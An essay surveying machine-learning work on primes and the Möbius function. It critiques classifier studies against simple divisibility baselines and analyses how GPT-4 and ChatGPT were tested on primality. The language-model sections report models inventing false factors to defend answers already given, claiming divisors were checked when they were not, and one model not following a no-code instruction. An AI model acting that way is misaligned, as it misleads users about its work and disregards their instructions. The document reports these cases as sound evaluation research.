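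The number theorist Peter Sarnak asked whether any function that a program can compute in polynomial time correlates with μ. Kalai and colleagues explain that if none does, no program can factor whole numbers in polynomial time. Sarnak expects that fast factoring is possible.

### Pozdnyakov's theorems

In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) used bounds of this kind to derive limits on training. He considered two encodings of n. In one, the network receives the remainders of n on division by each of d different primes. In the other, it receives the d digits of n in base p, for a fixed prime p. In both, each remainder or digit becomes a point on a circle. For example, a remainder of 1 on division by 3 becomes the point a third of the way round. In base 2, the digits 0 and 1 become +1 and −1.

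The network can have any number of fully connected layers of any width, with Gaussian starting weights. Its loss is the squared error averaged over every number in the range, so training isn't limited by a shortage of examples. At each step, noisy gradient descent limits the size of the gradient, adds Gaussian noise and moves the parameters. The number of steps T, the limit R on the gradient and the inverse of the noise level τ may each grow only as a fixed power of d.

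Both theorems compare the trained network with a program that always answers 0. That program's average squared error is about 0.61, the share of numbers not divisible by any square greater than 1. With remainders as input (Theorem 1.1), the chance that the network improves on this error by even a fixed power of 1/d shrinks faster than any power of 1/d. With base-p digits (Theorem 1.2), the chance is below e^(−A·d^(1/10)) for some positive constant A. Both bounds hold only for large enough d. They do not rule out a network learning which numbers have square factors, which is consistent with David Lowry-Duda's experiments with transformers.

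The variance bound for parity needed a random target, but μ is a single fixed function. Pozdnyakov gets around this with a symmetry called equivariance, an idea he traces to Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera. In this encoding, adding 1 to the third base-p digit of every number, with p − 1 wrapping round to 0, rotates one of the points around its circle. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian starting weights, so on average the network learns the shifted function exactly as well as the original. A method that learned μ would therefore also learn every shifted version of it, and the bound can be applied to a target chosen at random from this large family.

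For functions with values +1 and −1, such as the Liouville function, the chance of improving on the baseline by at least ε is no more than

(R/2τ) × √(T × A) + A/ε

Here A is what Pozdnyakov calls the alignment, the largest average squared correlation that any single function can have with the disguised versions of the target. If A were 2⁻⁴⁰, for example, 10,000 steps with R/τ = 100 and ε = 0.01 would give a chance of about half a per cent.

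The number theory comes in because the alignment equals the largest squared correlation between the target and a digital character. A digital character multiplies together the circle points for some of the digits or remainders, each raised to some power. In base 2, the characters are the parities of subsets of the digits, which Green and Bourgain had already studied. Pozdnyakov extended their work to odd primes and proved that, for numbers with d digits in base p and d large enough,

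| Σ μ(n)χ(n) | < p^(d − d^(1/10))

for every digital character χ. For remainders, each character reduces to a single wave that turns through the same angle from one number to the next. Harold Davenport proved in 1937 that the correlation between μ and any such wave shrinks faster than any power of 1/log N, where N is the size of the range.

These bounds are very weak for numbers of practical size. For numbers with 1,024 binary digits, the bound on the correlation is only one quarter. The bound reaches 2⁻²⁰, which would give the alignment of 2⁻⁴⁰ in the example, at about ten trillion binary digits. If the signs behaved like coin flips, fewer than 50 would be enough. The theorems therefore establish how difficulty grows in the long run, but applying them to 20-digit numbers relies on the unproved belief that μ is as random as it looks.

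Pozdnyakov proved similar limits for equivariant kernel methods, such as support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, and for statistical query algorithms that ask only about correlations. He also considered functions that assign +1 or −1 to each prime and multiply the signs for composite numbers. Learning such a function with randomly chosen signs requires exponentially many steps or exponentially fine precision, even without equivariance. But if only 2 has the sign −1, the function is easy to predict in part from a number's binary digits, because it depends only on how many zeros the number ends with in binary.

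### Why primes are a different target

The theorems don't show that training cannot find the primality function. The Möbius function doesn't separate primes from composites, since it is −1 both for the prime 7,919 and for 7,918, which is 2 × 37 × 107. More importantly, a number's small divisors partly predict whether it is prime.

The last binary digit helps predict whether a number is prime. For numbers below ten million, a program that always answered 0.066, the share that are prime, would have an average squared error of about 0.062. Answering 0 for even numbers and 0.133 for odd ones lowers that error by about 7 per cent. For numbers of d binary digits, the absolute reduction is roughly 2/d². The theorems rule out improvements of that size for μ, but a network can achieve one for primes by putting weight on the last digit alone.

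Pozdnyakov's paper also shows that some other simple combinations of digits help little in recognising primes. His digital prime number theorem concerns linear conditions on the base-p digits, which specify the remainder when a sum of chosen multiples of the digits is divided by p. In base 2, one such condition is that the number of ones is even. About half of all primes meet it. For example, 7,901 does, with ten ones in binary, but 7,919 has eleven. The same holds for a condition on any single digit except the last, or on the sum of any set of digits other than the last digit alone. If several independent conditions apply at once, the primes are still divided equally among the possible combinations of results, as long as the number of conditions grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of digits.

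The exception is a set of linear conditions that fixes the last digit. In base 3, the only prime ending in 0 is 3, and the other primes are split evenly between those ending in 1 and those ending in 2. Beyond the last digit, these conditions give no information about whether a number is prime.

The theorem does not cover every pattern in the digits. For example, a binary number is divisible by 3 if alternately adding and subtracting its digits gives a multiple of 3. That isn't a linear condition in the theorem's sense, because in base 2 the theorem covers only whether sums are odd or even. Almhaithawi and colleagues' network did learn remainders on division by 3 from binary digits, so gradient descent can sometimes find such patterns.

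Pozdnyakov says a method could avoid his bounds by encoding the numbers differently, by breaking the equivariance so that it responds differently to rotated inputs, or by using a learning algorithm outside the classes he studied. He adds that this is easy to do. A transformer that receives base-p digits as tokens, learns its own representation of each token and trains by stochastic gradient descent does all three. Charton's transformers also fall outside the theorems.

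Pozdnyakov nevertheless expects that no such method will learn the Möbius function in any meaningful sense. This conjecture is plausible because nobody knows a fast way to compute μ for large numbers without factoring them. Tests based on repeated squaring, by contrast, can quickly check whether a number is prime without finding its factors.

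## Testing a trained prime classifier against simple rules

A trained network that is right 92 per cent of the time on numbers below one million may have learned nothing about primes. From 2 to 999,999 there are 78,498 primes and 921,500 composites, so a rule that always answers "composite" is right 92.2 per cent of the time.

To judge such a network, we first fix the range and decide how to choose the test numbers, because the share of primes depends on both. That share determines the base rate, which is the score for always giving the more common answer. We then list the simple rules that a network could pick up from its input encoding and score them on the same test numbers.

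Primes and composites need separate scores. Recall on primes is the share of primes that a classifier accepts, and recall on composites is the share of composites that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted numbers that are prime. The table gives these scores for numbers below one million. Each rule that rejects multiples of small primes also rejects those primes themselves, but they make up at most 25 of the 78,498 primes in this range.

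| Rule | Accuracy | Composites rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "composite" | 92.2% | 100% | none accepted |
| Reject multiples of 2 | 57.8% | 54.3% | 15.7% |
| Reject multiples of 2, 3 and 5 | 81.2% | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Reject multiples of the primes up to 13 | 88.7% | 87.7% | 40.9% |
| Reject multiples of the primes up to 97 | 95.8% | 95.4% | 65% |

Accuracy is a poor way to rank the rules in the table. Rejecting multiples of 2, 3 and 5 keeps nearly every prime and removes four in five composites, yet it scores 11 points lower than always answering "composite". A rule of this kind has to reject multiples of every prime up to 31 before it becomes more accurate than "always composite". A network trained for plain accuracy could therefore learn to detect several divisors and still never answer "prime".

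The last rule in the table is weaker than it looks, because it accepts all of the roughly 42,000 composites below one million that have no prime factor under 100. Each of these is a product of exactly two primes, since 101 × 101 × 101 is more than a million. The smallest is 10,201, or 101 × 101. The rule would score only 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of these composites and primes. Such composites make up less than 5 per cent of a random sample, so a network should be tested on them separately to find out whether it has learned more than small divisors.

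The last check is to test the network on larger numbers without retraining it. A network that had learned to divide by only the 168 primes below 1,000 would make its first mistake at 1,018,081, which is 1,009 × 1,009.

### A grid with sides of 150

In *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, Lee and Kim (2024) reported a network that accepted over 99 per cent of primes and rejected 79 per cent of other numbers. A rule that rejects multiples of 2, 3 and 5 has very similar figures, but on a different range of numbers. Lee and Kim trained on numbers from 0 to one million and described a test on numbers from one million to three million, so the rule has to be scored again on that test range.

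The encoding makes the rule easy to learn. It represents each number by a single 1 in a 150 × 150 × 150 grid of zeros. The third coordinate of the 1 is the number's remainder on division by 150. Since 150 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 5, that remainder shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number. The remainders for 7,919 and 7,921 are 119 and 121, two of the 40 values that no multiple of 2, 3 or 5 can have. The remainder for 7,917 is 117, a multiple of 3, so 7,917 is also a multiple of 3. A network only has to learn which of the 150 possible remainders occur for primes, and it can do that without any division.

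| | Lee and Kim's network | Three-divisor rule, 0 to 3 million | Three-divisor rule, 1 to 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes accepted | 99.94% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Non-primes rejected | 79.04% | 79.05% | 78.78% |
| Precision | 27.04% | 27.10% | 25.93% |
| Accuracy | 80.55% | 80.56% | 80.25% |

The rule explains the result almost completely. The match is closest over the full range from 0 to three million, which includes the training numbers. Together, Lee and Kim's scores imply that about 7.2 per cent of their test numbers were prime, which is the share below three million. The share from one million to three million is 6.9 per cent. The test may have included the training range by mistake, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. In a later test on numbers from four million to six million, the network rejected 78 per cent of non-primes and had a precision of 24 per cent,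 and the rule gives the same two figures.

Lee and Kim tested whether their network was imitating the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by crossing out the multiples of each prime in turn. They left the numbers below 10,000 out of training, trained on larger numbers than they tested on, and started the range at 10⁸ or 10¹². The scores hardly changed, so they concluded that the network was not sieving and saw signs of "a deep level of abstraction and generalization". But the scores would also stay the same if the network were using the three-divisor rule. The grid has room for only 3,375,000 numbers, so for the larger ranges it must record each number's distance from the starting point. This shifts the 40 positions by the same amount in training and testing.

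The rule also fits how little data the network needed. It reached its best scores after seeing less than 5 per cent of the training set, and even 50,000 numbers would provide over 300 examples for each position, which is plenty for this rule. When Lee and Kim gave more weight to mistakes on primes, the network switched from rejecting everything to accepting nearly all primes, then stayed the same for weights from 7 to 25. The rule explains this plateau. In training, about 29 per cent of the numbers in the 40 positions are prime and almost none of the others are, so once the weight is high enough for the network to accept the 40 positions, raising it further changes nothing. In theory the switch should come at a weight of about 2.4, but the network still accepted no primes at 3.

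Their breakdown of the mistakes is the one result that does not fully fit the rule. They reported that the network accepted 71 per cent of the products of two primes, 30 per cent of the products of three and 8 per cent of the products of four. The rule predicts this decline, because a number with more prime factors is more likely to have 2, 3 or 5 among them, but it would accept only about 60 per cent of the products of two primes. The reported rates also imply roughly 460,000 mistakes in the test range, while the recall figure allows for about 390,000.

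Changing the grid would test this explanation. With sides of 154 (2 × 7 × 11), the third coordinate would show divisibility by 2, 7 and 11 instead. If the network relies on that coordinate, it should then reject only about 66 per cent of non-primes.

### Decision trees that missed the even numbers

The experiment in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* has the opposite problem, because its classifier did worse than a rule it should have learned quickly. Kolpakov and Rocke trained on 80 per cent of the numbers in each range and tested on the rest. Their tables imply that the trees labelled 33.7 per cent of primes and 30.0 per cent of composites as prime for 18-bit numbers, and 34.8 and 32.1 per cent for 24-bit numbers.

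The last binary digit separates 18-bit primes from composites far better than the trees do. A rule that labels every odd number prime accepts all the primes except 2, along with 45 per cent of the composites. Its precision is 17.5 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent for the trees and 8.8 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy again ranks the trees and the rule in the wrong order, at 66.9 and 58.8 per cent, because the trees label fewer numbers prime. Labelling every number composite scores higher than both, at 91.2 per cent.

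A decision tree sorts examples by testing one input at a time, and training picks the tests that best separate the classes. Here the last binary digit was one of the inputs, and only one even number is prime, so that digit should have been among the first tests. The trees accepted about 30 per cent of all numbers. If they had rejected every even number and accepted odd numbers at random, they would have accepted about 60 per cent of the odd numbers, and so about 60 per cent of the primes. They accepted only about half that share of the primes.

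Kolpakov and Rocke attributed the failure to the randomness of the primes, but that cannot explain why the trees made so little use of the last digit. A fault in the set-up is more likely. For instance, the numbers may have been paired with the wrong labels, or the automatic search for settings may have chosen poor ones. We cannot tell from the published figures whether either happened. Until someone finds the cause, the experiment is weak evidence about what decision trees can learn and even weaker evidence about primes.

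They also reported that the true positive rate falls as the numbers get longer. That rate is normally the share of primes that the classifier accepts, which rose slightly, from 33.7 to 34.8 per cent. The figure that fell, from 3.0 to 2.2 per cent, is correctly accepted primes as a share of all numbers. It cannot exceed the share of numbers that are prime, so it tends to fall as primes become rarer.

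The paper cites an earlier experiment by the physicist Yang-Hui He, in which a small neural network recognised only about one in a thousand primes. The primes need not be random to explain this result either. A network that answers "prime" only when it estimates the chance to be above one half will almost never give that answer until it has learned to rule out the multiples of many small primes.

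### How short a description the primes have

Kolpakov and Rocke also argued on theoretical grounds that learning the primes must fail. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. They considered the string of N binary digits whose kth digit is 1 if k is prime and 0 otherwise, and argued that for large N no program much shorter than N bits can print it.

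The argument treats primes as random draws, in which each prime p up to N has probability 1/p. The average information in one draw, its entropy, is then the sum of (ln p)/p over those primes, which grows like ln N. There are about N/ln N primes up to N. If each one came from a separate and independent draw, the whole list would contain

(N / ln N) × ln N = N

units of information, about as much as N random digits.

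Kolpakov and Rocke acknowledged two weaknesses. The probabilities 1/p do not add up to 1, since their sum keeps growing with N, and the assumption of independence does not fully hold. The second weakness means that the calculation does not apply to the primes, because the primes up to N are a fixed list that anyone can work out, not a set of independent draws.

Their conclusion would be too strong even for a random string with the same number of ones. Among 24-bit numbers, 6.4 per cent are prime. A string in which each digit is independently 1 with that probability can be compressed to about 34 per cent of its length, since long runs of zeros carry little information. The actual string is even more regular, because every even position after position 2 holds a zero, and this rule alone describes half the string.

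A short sieve program can describe which 24-bit numbers are prime far more briefly than a string with one digit for each number. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number 24, while the string has 16,777,216 digits.

Kolpakov and Rocke noted that such a program exists and derived from it an upper bound of about N − log₂ N bits, plus a constant, on the complexity of the primes up to 2ᴺ. This bound should be compared with the length of the string, which is 2ᴺ digits. For N = 24, the bound is about 20 bits plus a fixed set of instructions, while the string has nearly 17 million digits. Kolpakov and Rocke called the primes only "somewhat compressible" because they compared the bound with N, and N − log₂ N is close to N when N is large.

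The paper's theory also predicts a true positive rate of about (ln N)/N, where N is now the size of the range. For 24-bit numbers, that is about one in a million. The trees in the paper achieved 2.2 per cent on the measure it used, more than 20,000 times the predicted rate.

A network may be unable to learn the primes even though a short program can compute them. The pseudorandom generators used in cryptography are short programs that stretch a small secret key into a long string that no known fast method can predict without the key. Such a string has low Kolmogorov complexity but still looks random to a learner. Whether training finds a function depends on the method and the examples, as the work on parity showed.

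### A network that predicted without factoring

In *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) examined a related problem by training small transformers on the Möbius function μ(n) and on its square, which is 1 if n is squarefree (not divisible by any square greater than 1) and 0 otherwise. About 60.79 per cent of whole numbers (6/π²) are squarefree, so always answering "squarefree" would be correct about 60.79 per cent of the time.

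A network that receives ordinary digits can beat this base rate by learning a simple rule. It can recognise multiples of 4, 9, 25 and so on, and answer "squarefree" for the rest. Checking only those three squares gives about 97 per cent accuracy. Lowry-Duda wanted to know whether a network could learn anything beyond this, so he chose an encoding that hides divisibility by squares.

The network received the remainders of n on division by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. The remainder for 2 does not show whether n is a multiple of 4, since it is 0 for both 12 and 14. Together, though, the 100 remainders identify every number up to about 10²¹⁹, and the experiment only used numbers up to 10¹³. The remainders therefore determined the answer, but finding it seemed to require reconstructing n from them.

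The transformers had four layers and about ten million parameters. Lowry-Duda drew two million different numbers at random, trained on 1.8 million and kept the other 200,000 for evaluation. The best accuracy on squarefreeness reached 70.64 per cent within two rounds of 100,000 examples and did not improve with longer training. For μ(n) itself, which has three possible values, accuracy reached 50.98 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for always answering 0.

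If the network had learned to reconstruct n, it should have been able to do related tasks. Lowry-Duda tried five of them with similar transformers:

- Given the remainders for the first ten primes, output n. The networks failed completely.
- Given all 100 remainders, decide whether n is in the lower half of the range. They did no better than chance.
- Given all 100 remainders, find the remainder of n on division by 4. They did poorly.
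- Given the remainders for every prime in the list except 3, find the remainder for 3. They did no better than chance.
- Given the remainders for the next hundred primes, from 547 to 1,223, decide whether n is squarefree. They did no better than chance.

The last failure was the most useful because remainders modulo those larger primes also identify n uniquely, so a network that reconstructed numbers from remainders should still have worked. The failure is what we would expect if the network relied on remainders modulo particular small primes, which were no longer among its inputs.

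Lowry-Duda therefore gave the network only the remainders after division by 2 and 3. Its accuracy was 70.1 per cent, so the other 98 remainders had added about half a percentage point.

The explanation takes a few lines. Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number. The even squarefree numbers up to some limit therefore match the odd ones up to half that limit, and there are half as many of them. Two-thirds of squarefree numbers are odd and one-third are even. Since odd and even numbers are equally common overall,

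P(squarefree | odd) = (2/3 × 0.6079) / (1/2) = 0.8105

P(squarefree | even) = (1/3 × 0.6079) / (1/2) = 0.4052

where the bar again means "given". The best guess from this information is "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones. It is right 81.05 per cent of the time on odd numbers and 59.48 per cent of the time on even ones, or 70.26 per cent overall.

Taking the remainder on division by 3 into account as well changes the probabilities but not the best guess. Even numbers that are not multiples of 3 are squarefree about 46 per cent of the time, still less than half, and odd multiples of 3 about 61 per cent, still more than half. Changing the best guess takes more primes. Odd multiples of 105 (3 × 5 × 7) are squarefree only 44 per cent of the time. Lowry-Duda calculated that using divisibility by the first 25 primes raises the score to 70.34 per cent. The best network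 scored 70.64 per cent in the printed results, which cover 20,000 numbers. Chance alone typically shifts the score on a sample of that size by about 0.3 points, so the result gives no reason to suspect that the network had learned anything more than divisibility by these primes.

The network classified 37 per cent of the test numbers as not squarefree, whereas a rule that rejects every even number would reject half. The network could accept some even numbers with little loss of accuracy, because even numbers with no other small factor are squarefree almost half the time. Two classifiers can therefore have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on many numbers, which is another reason to report results for each class separately.

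The result for μ(n) has the same explanation. Answering 0 for even numbers and +1 for odd ones is right about 50 per cent of the time, without distinguishing +1 from −1. When Lowry-Duda removed every number with a square factor, leaving only the signs to predict, accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. In the full task, the networks had shifted between +1 and −1 from one stage of training to another with no consistent pattern. This failure to predict the sign is what one would expect from Möbius randomness, and it agrees with Pozdnyakov's theorems, although they cover a different kind of training.

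### Predicting and computing

Lowry-Duda found that other mathematicians tended to look for algorithms the network might be using to compute μ(n), which misled them because training had rewarded it only for predicting. Computing a function requires a method that gives the right value for every input, while predicting it requires only some quantity that correlates with it. For example, whether n is even correlates with whether it is squarefree, but no amount of training on evenness alone will enable a system to determine whether 7,921 has a square factor.

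The same distinction applies to primes. Rejecting multiples of 2, 3 and 5 predicts primality well, while trial division up to the square root computes it. Each extra divisor improves the prediction, and a complete list for a fixed range turns it into a computation within that range. Lee and Kim's network could have learned some further divisors, but it used only the three that its encoding displayed.

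Lowry-Duda calls small transformers one-sided oracles because success shows that the input contains information about the answer, but failure does not show that the information is missing. In his control experiments, for example, the transformers learned nothing from the remainders for the second hundred primes, even though those remainders determine whether n is squarefree. He ends with a challenge to train a system that distinguishes μ(n) = +1 from μ(n) = −1 with more than 51 per cent accuracy, using any inputs computable from n in polynomial time.

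### Help supplied in advance

A classifier can also beat every simple rule because its designers supplied part of the solution. Egri and Shultz (2006), in *A Compositional Neural-network Solution to Prime-number Testing*, trained networks on the numbers from 21 to 360, written in binary. Their method, knowledge-based cascade-correlation, starts with a very small network and enlarges it during training. At each stage it can add either a new unit or a previously trained network, choosing the one whose output best tracks the remaining errors.

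Egri and Shultz supplied 19 such networks, each trained to recognise multiples of one number from 2 to 20. With these, the method averaged 98.7 per cent on 34 numbers held out of training. It scored 75.1 per cent when the supplied networks had random weights, and 73.1 per cent when it could add only single units. They pointed out that always answering "composite" would score 81 per cent on this range, which is higher than both of those comparison scores. A rule that rejected only multiples of 2, 3 and 5 would score 92.4 per cent.

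In 17 of 20 runs, training added the networks for 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, in that order. It used the last binary digit to reject even numbers. It left out the networks for composite divisors, which were redundant, and the one for 19, which isn't needed for numbers below 361. Nobody specified which of the 19 tests to use or how to combine them. But Egri and Shultz had supplied the divisibility tests, and had trained them on every number from 2 to 360, including the 34 in the final test. The result shows that training can assemble trial division from working divisibility tests, which is a much weaker result than learning primality from labels.

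Their network had nine binary inputs, enough for numbers up to 511, so a test on larger numbers would have taken little extra work. Between 361 and 511, only two composites have no prime factor up to 17: 361 (19 × 19) and 437 (19 × 23). A network that combined the six divisors perfectly would accept both as prime. Any other mistakes would mean that the divisibility networks had not learned a rule that extends beyond their training range.

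A difference in accuracy can sometimes be explained by the proportion of primes in the data alone. *Machine Learnability as a Measure of Order in Aperiodic Sequences* applied an image-recognition model to the Ulam spiral, in which the whole numbers wind outwards from the centre of a square grid and the primes are marked. The model was more accurate when trained on blocks from the region around 500 million than on blocks from below 25 million, and the paper interprets this as evidence of more easily learned order in the higher region. But primes are rarer there. A rule that labels every number composite would be right for 95.0 per cent of numbers near 500 million and 93.7 per cent of those below 25 million. If the accuracy counts individual numbers, a model that had learned no order could therefore score 1.3 points higher in the upper region.

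A number's position in the spiral also shows whether it is even. Each step along the spiral moves to a neighbouring cell and adds 1, so odd and even numbers alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and every prime except 2 is on one colour. An image model can learn this pattern from a small block of cells. To show that the model had learned more than this, the study would have to compare it, separately in each region, with a rule that uses only the cell's chessboard colour.

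*Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (December 2025) tests a transformer on a sequence that represents each whole number as a tree built from its prime factorisation. A number's tree shows whether it is prime, because the factoring has already been done. Predicting a tree from its neighbours is harder, but much of that is possible without factoring. Every second tree belongs to an even number and every third to a multiple of 3, so a suitable baseline would be a program that repeats these cycles for a few small primes. Beating that baseline would show that the transformer had found some further regularity in the sequence, but not that it could tell from the digits of 7,919 whether the number is prime.

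*Neural Prime Sieves* (April 2026) gave its network remainders and a starting number known to be prime. Suppose the task is to decide whether p + 2 is prime when p is. If p leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, then 3 divides p + 2, which rules out about half of all primes p. Similarly, 7,919 leaves remainder 87 on division by 89, so 89 divides 7,921. A program can check the supplied remainders for such cases without any training, so the network has to beat that program.

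## Testing language models on prime numbers

Commercial language models learn mostly from text, some of it about mathematics. Their developers don't usually train them on long lists of numbers labelled prime or composite, which is how Lee and Kim trained their network. A model could therefore answer "Is 7,919 prime?" in at least four ways.

A language model asked whether 7,919 is prime could recall the answer, since 7,919 is the thousandth prime and appears in many lists. It could work out the answer in a single forward pass and begin its reply with "yes" or "no". It could write out a test, such as trial division by the 23 primes below the square root of 7,919, and then answer. If it has a programming tool, it could run a short program and report the result.

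All four can give the right answer for a four-digit number, so a correct reply doesn't show which one the model used. With a programming tool, a model can also test much longer numbers, because an ordinary computer can run the Miller–Rabin test on a 300-digit number in a fraction of a second. The model only has to write the program correctly and copy the number accurately. It is still unclear how well models do without tools, either in a single pass or in a long written calculation.

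### Separating the four abilities

A model that classifies random 20-digit numbers correctly cannot be recalling the answers from its training text, because no text could list all the primes of up to 20 digits. Famous primes need a separate test that compares them with random primes of the same length and with composites that resemble them.

To test a single pass, we have to limit the model's reply to one word and switch off any hidden reasoning. Many current models write reasoning that the user doesn't see, so a short reply can follow a long calculation. When a model without hidden reasoning answers first and explains afterwards, the answer still comes from a single pass.

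Telling a model not to run code may not stop it from doing so. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, gave three models this instruction before asking them to make 24 from four given numbers. Gemini and DeepSeek complied, but the researchers had to disable ChatGPT's programming tool.

| Ability | Numbers to use | Output allowed | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Famous primes, compared with random primes and lookalikes | One word | Off |
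| Single pass | Random 20-digit numbers | One word, no hidden reasoning | Off |
| Written test | The same 20-digit numbers | As long as needed | Off |
| Running code | Numbers of 300 digits or more | As long as needed | On |

Tests of language models, like tests of other prime classifiers, need separate scores for primes, composites, and composites without small factors. About nine in ten random 20-digit composites have a factor below 100, so in a combined score these easier cases would hide mistakes on the rest.

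### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known test of a language model on primes took its numbers from an experiment on how models defend wrong answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, whether each of 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. They used only primes so that a model that wrongly answered "no" would tend to support its answer with false factors, which are easy to check.

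In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou used the same primes to compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). They asked each version to think step by step and then answer yes or no. Accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. The press reported the result within days, including Fortune (Confino, *Over just a few months*, 2023), and some users took it as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

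Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. On such a test, a program that always answers "prime" scores 100 per cent and one that always answers "composite" scores 0, though neither does any arithmetic. Both would score 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4's score could therefore have fallen sharply because its usual answer changed, without any loss of ability.

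To check this, Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composites from the same range, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that both versions of both models were mostly guessing. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which come from its long initial training, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning (cheaper, later training) can easily change.

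The October 2023 revision of the study added 500 composites drawn at random from the range. On this larger test set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues published enough detail to calculate separate scores for primes and composites. The last column of the table gives each model version's estimated accuracy on random numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, of which 11 per cent are prime.

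| | Primes accepted | Composites rejected | Accuracy, half primes | Accuracy, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% | 67.9% |
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 11.0% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 89.0% |
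| Last-digit rule | 100% | 67.4% | 83.7% | 71.0% |

On random numbers, the June version of GPT-4 would have beaten the March version by about 16 points, simply because most numbers are composite.

The last-digit rule rejects numbers that end in 5 or an even digit and accepts the rest. Its scores are very close to those of GPT-4 in March, and the transcripts that Chen and colleagues printed also fit the rule. The March version correctly rejected 16,450 as even and 9,175 as a multiple of 5, but its output wrongly gave a remainder for 4,323 divided by 3, which is exactly 1,441. A rule that also rejected multiples of 3 would have scored 91.2 per cent on the balanced test, well above GPT-4.

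The last-digit rule would also explain why the March version did so badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, none of which ends in 5 or an even digit. Only about 5 per cent of the composites in the range have no factor below 30, so the random sample of 500 probably contained fewer than 30 such numbers. Similar totals don't prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit, but Chen and colleagues released the models' responses, so anyone can check the last digits of the 147 composites that the March version accepted as prime.

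Narayanan and Kapoor's description of all four versions as "equally awful" is fair for composites without small factors but too harsh for the whole range. The March version's answers separated many easy composites from primes, while the June version rejected nearly every number.

The June version had also stopped writing out steps. Its replies averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]", down from 638 in March. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had raised accuracy on the balanced test from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent in March, but made almost no difference in June (51.0 and 51.1 per cent). The test therefore largely compared written reasoning in March with single-pass answers in June.

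Chen and colleagues attributed part of the decline to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow instructions. In *Scientific American*'s "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time", Zou said it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that bringing out the same capability now required slightly different prompts. The March results don't show that GPT-4 could test primes, so none of this is evidence that it lost the ability.

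### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

Zhang and colleagues found that, across three sets of questions, GPT-4 began about 96 per cent of its answers with "yes" or "no", before giving any reasons. It wrongly classified 374 of the 500 primes as composite, and ChatGPT misclassified 339. For example, GPT-4 factored 9,677 as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, it answered no.

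GPT-4 rejected its own false factors in 346 of the 374 cases, and ChatGPT in 125 of 339. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models often invented factors to stay consistent with an answer they had already given, even when they could recognise the error separately. But the original numbers were all prime, so "no" was the right answer to every check, and a model that usually said "no" to questions about divisibility would have done well. Including some true factors would have tested whether the models had this bias.

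When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, GPT-4's errors fell from 374 to 37 and ChatGPT's from 339 to 2. Because every number was again prime, these drops are not strong evidence that writing out a test works. Narayanan and Kapoor's results suggest that GPT-4 tended to answer "prime" after writing out steps, which could account for much of its improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also argued that a transformer cannot test primality in a single pass. Mehta and colleagues' hand-written transformer does so for numbers in this range, so any such limit applies only to longer numbers. GPT-4's errors at this size therefore probably reflect what it learned rather than a limit on what its architecture could compute.

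Even the reasoning a model writes before its answer may contain little calculation. Asked whether 19,997 was prime, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes from 3 to 139, wrote that none divided it, and correctly concluded that it was prime, but showed no division. Chen and colleagues read eight of its responses, seven of which reached the correct conclusion, and judged the logic mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor said that the models were only pretending to run the test. They would have counted a list of remainders as clear evidence of calculation, and a separate claim about each divisor, with no working shown, as a borderline case.

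In June 2023, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 17,077 as prime, but its method was unsound. It tried divisors only up to 13, skipping 25 of the primes up to the square root (about 130.7), yet its output described all of them as checked. The same method would have accepted 17,063 as prime, although that number is 113 × 151. In March, GPT-3.5 had answered "no" for 17,077 and then generated reasoning that correctly ended with the number being prime. Chen and colleagues counted this as an error because they scored the first answer.

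A grader can avoid these problems by asking for the remainder at each step, checking every remainder with a program, and comparing the written conclusion with the final answer.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Around New Year 2025, Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, gave five systems 25 numbers of up to 54 digits, three times each. OpenAI's o1, which writes long reasoning before it answers, did best. The other four scored similarly, slightly above the 53 to 64 per cent that three of them scored on exponents, logarithms and complex numbers.

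Most errors involved large primes, but the models did well on Mersenne primes of any size. These are primes that are one less than a power of 2, such as 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Proving that this number is prime by trial division takes almost 4,800 divisions. Yet the models often accepted 2²⁷ − 1 and 2²⁹ − 1 as prime, although both are composite. The first is 134,217,727, a multiple of 7, so trial division would find a factor on the fourth division.

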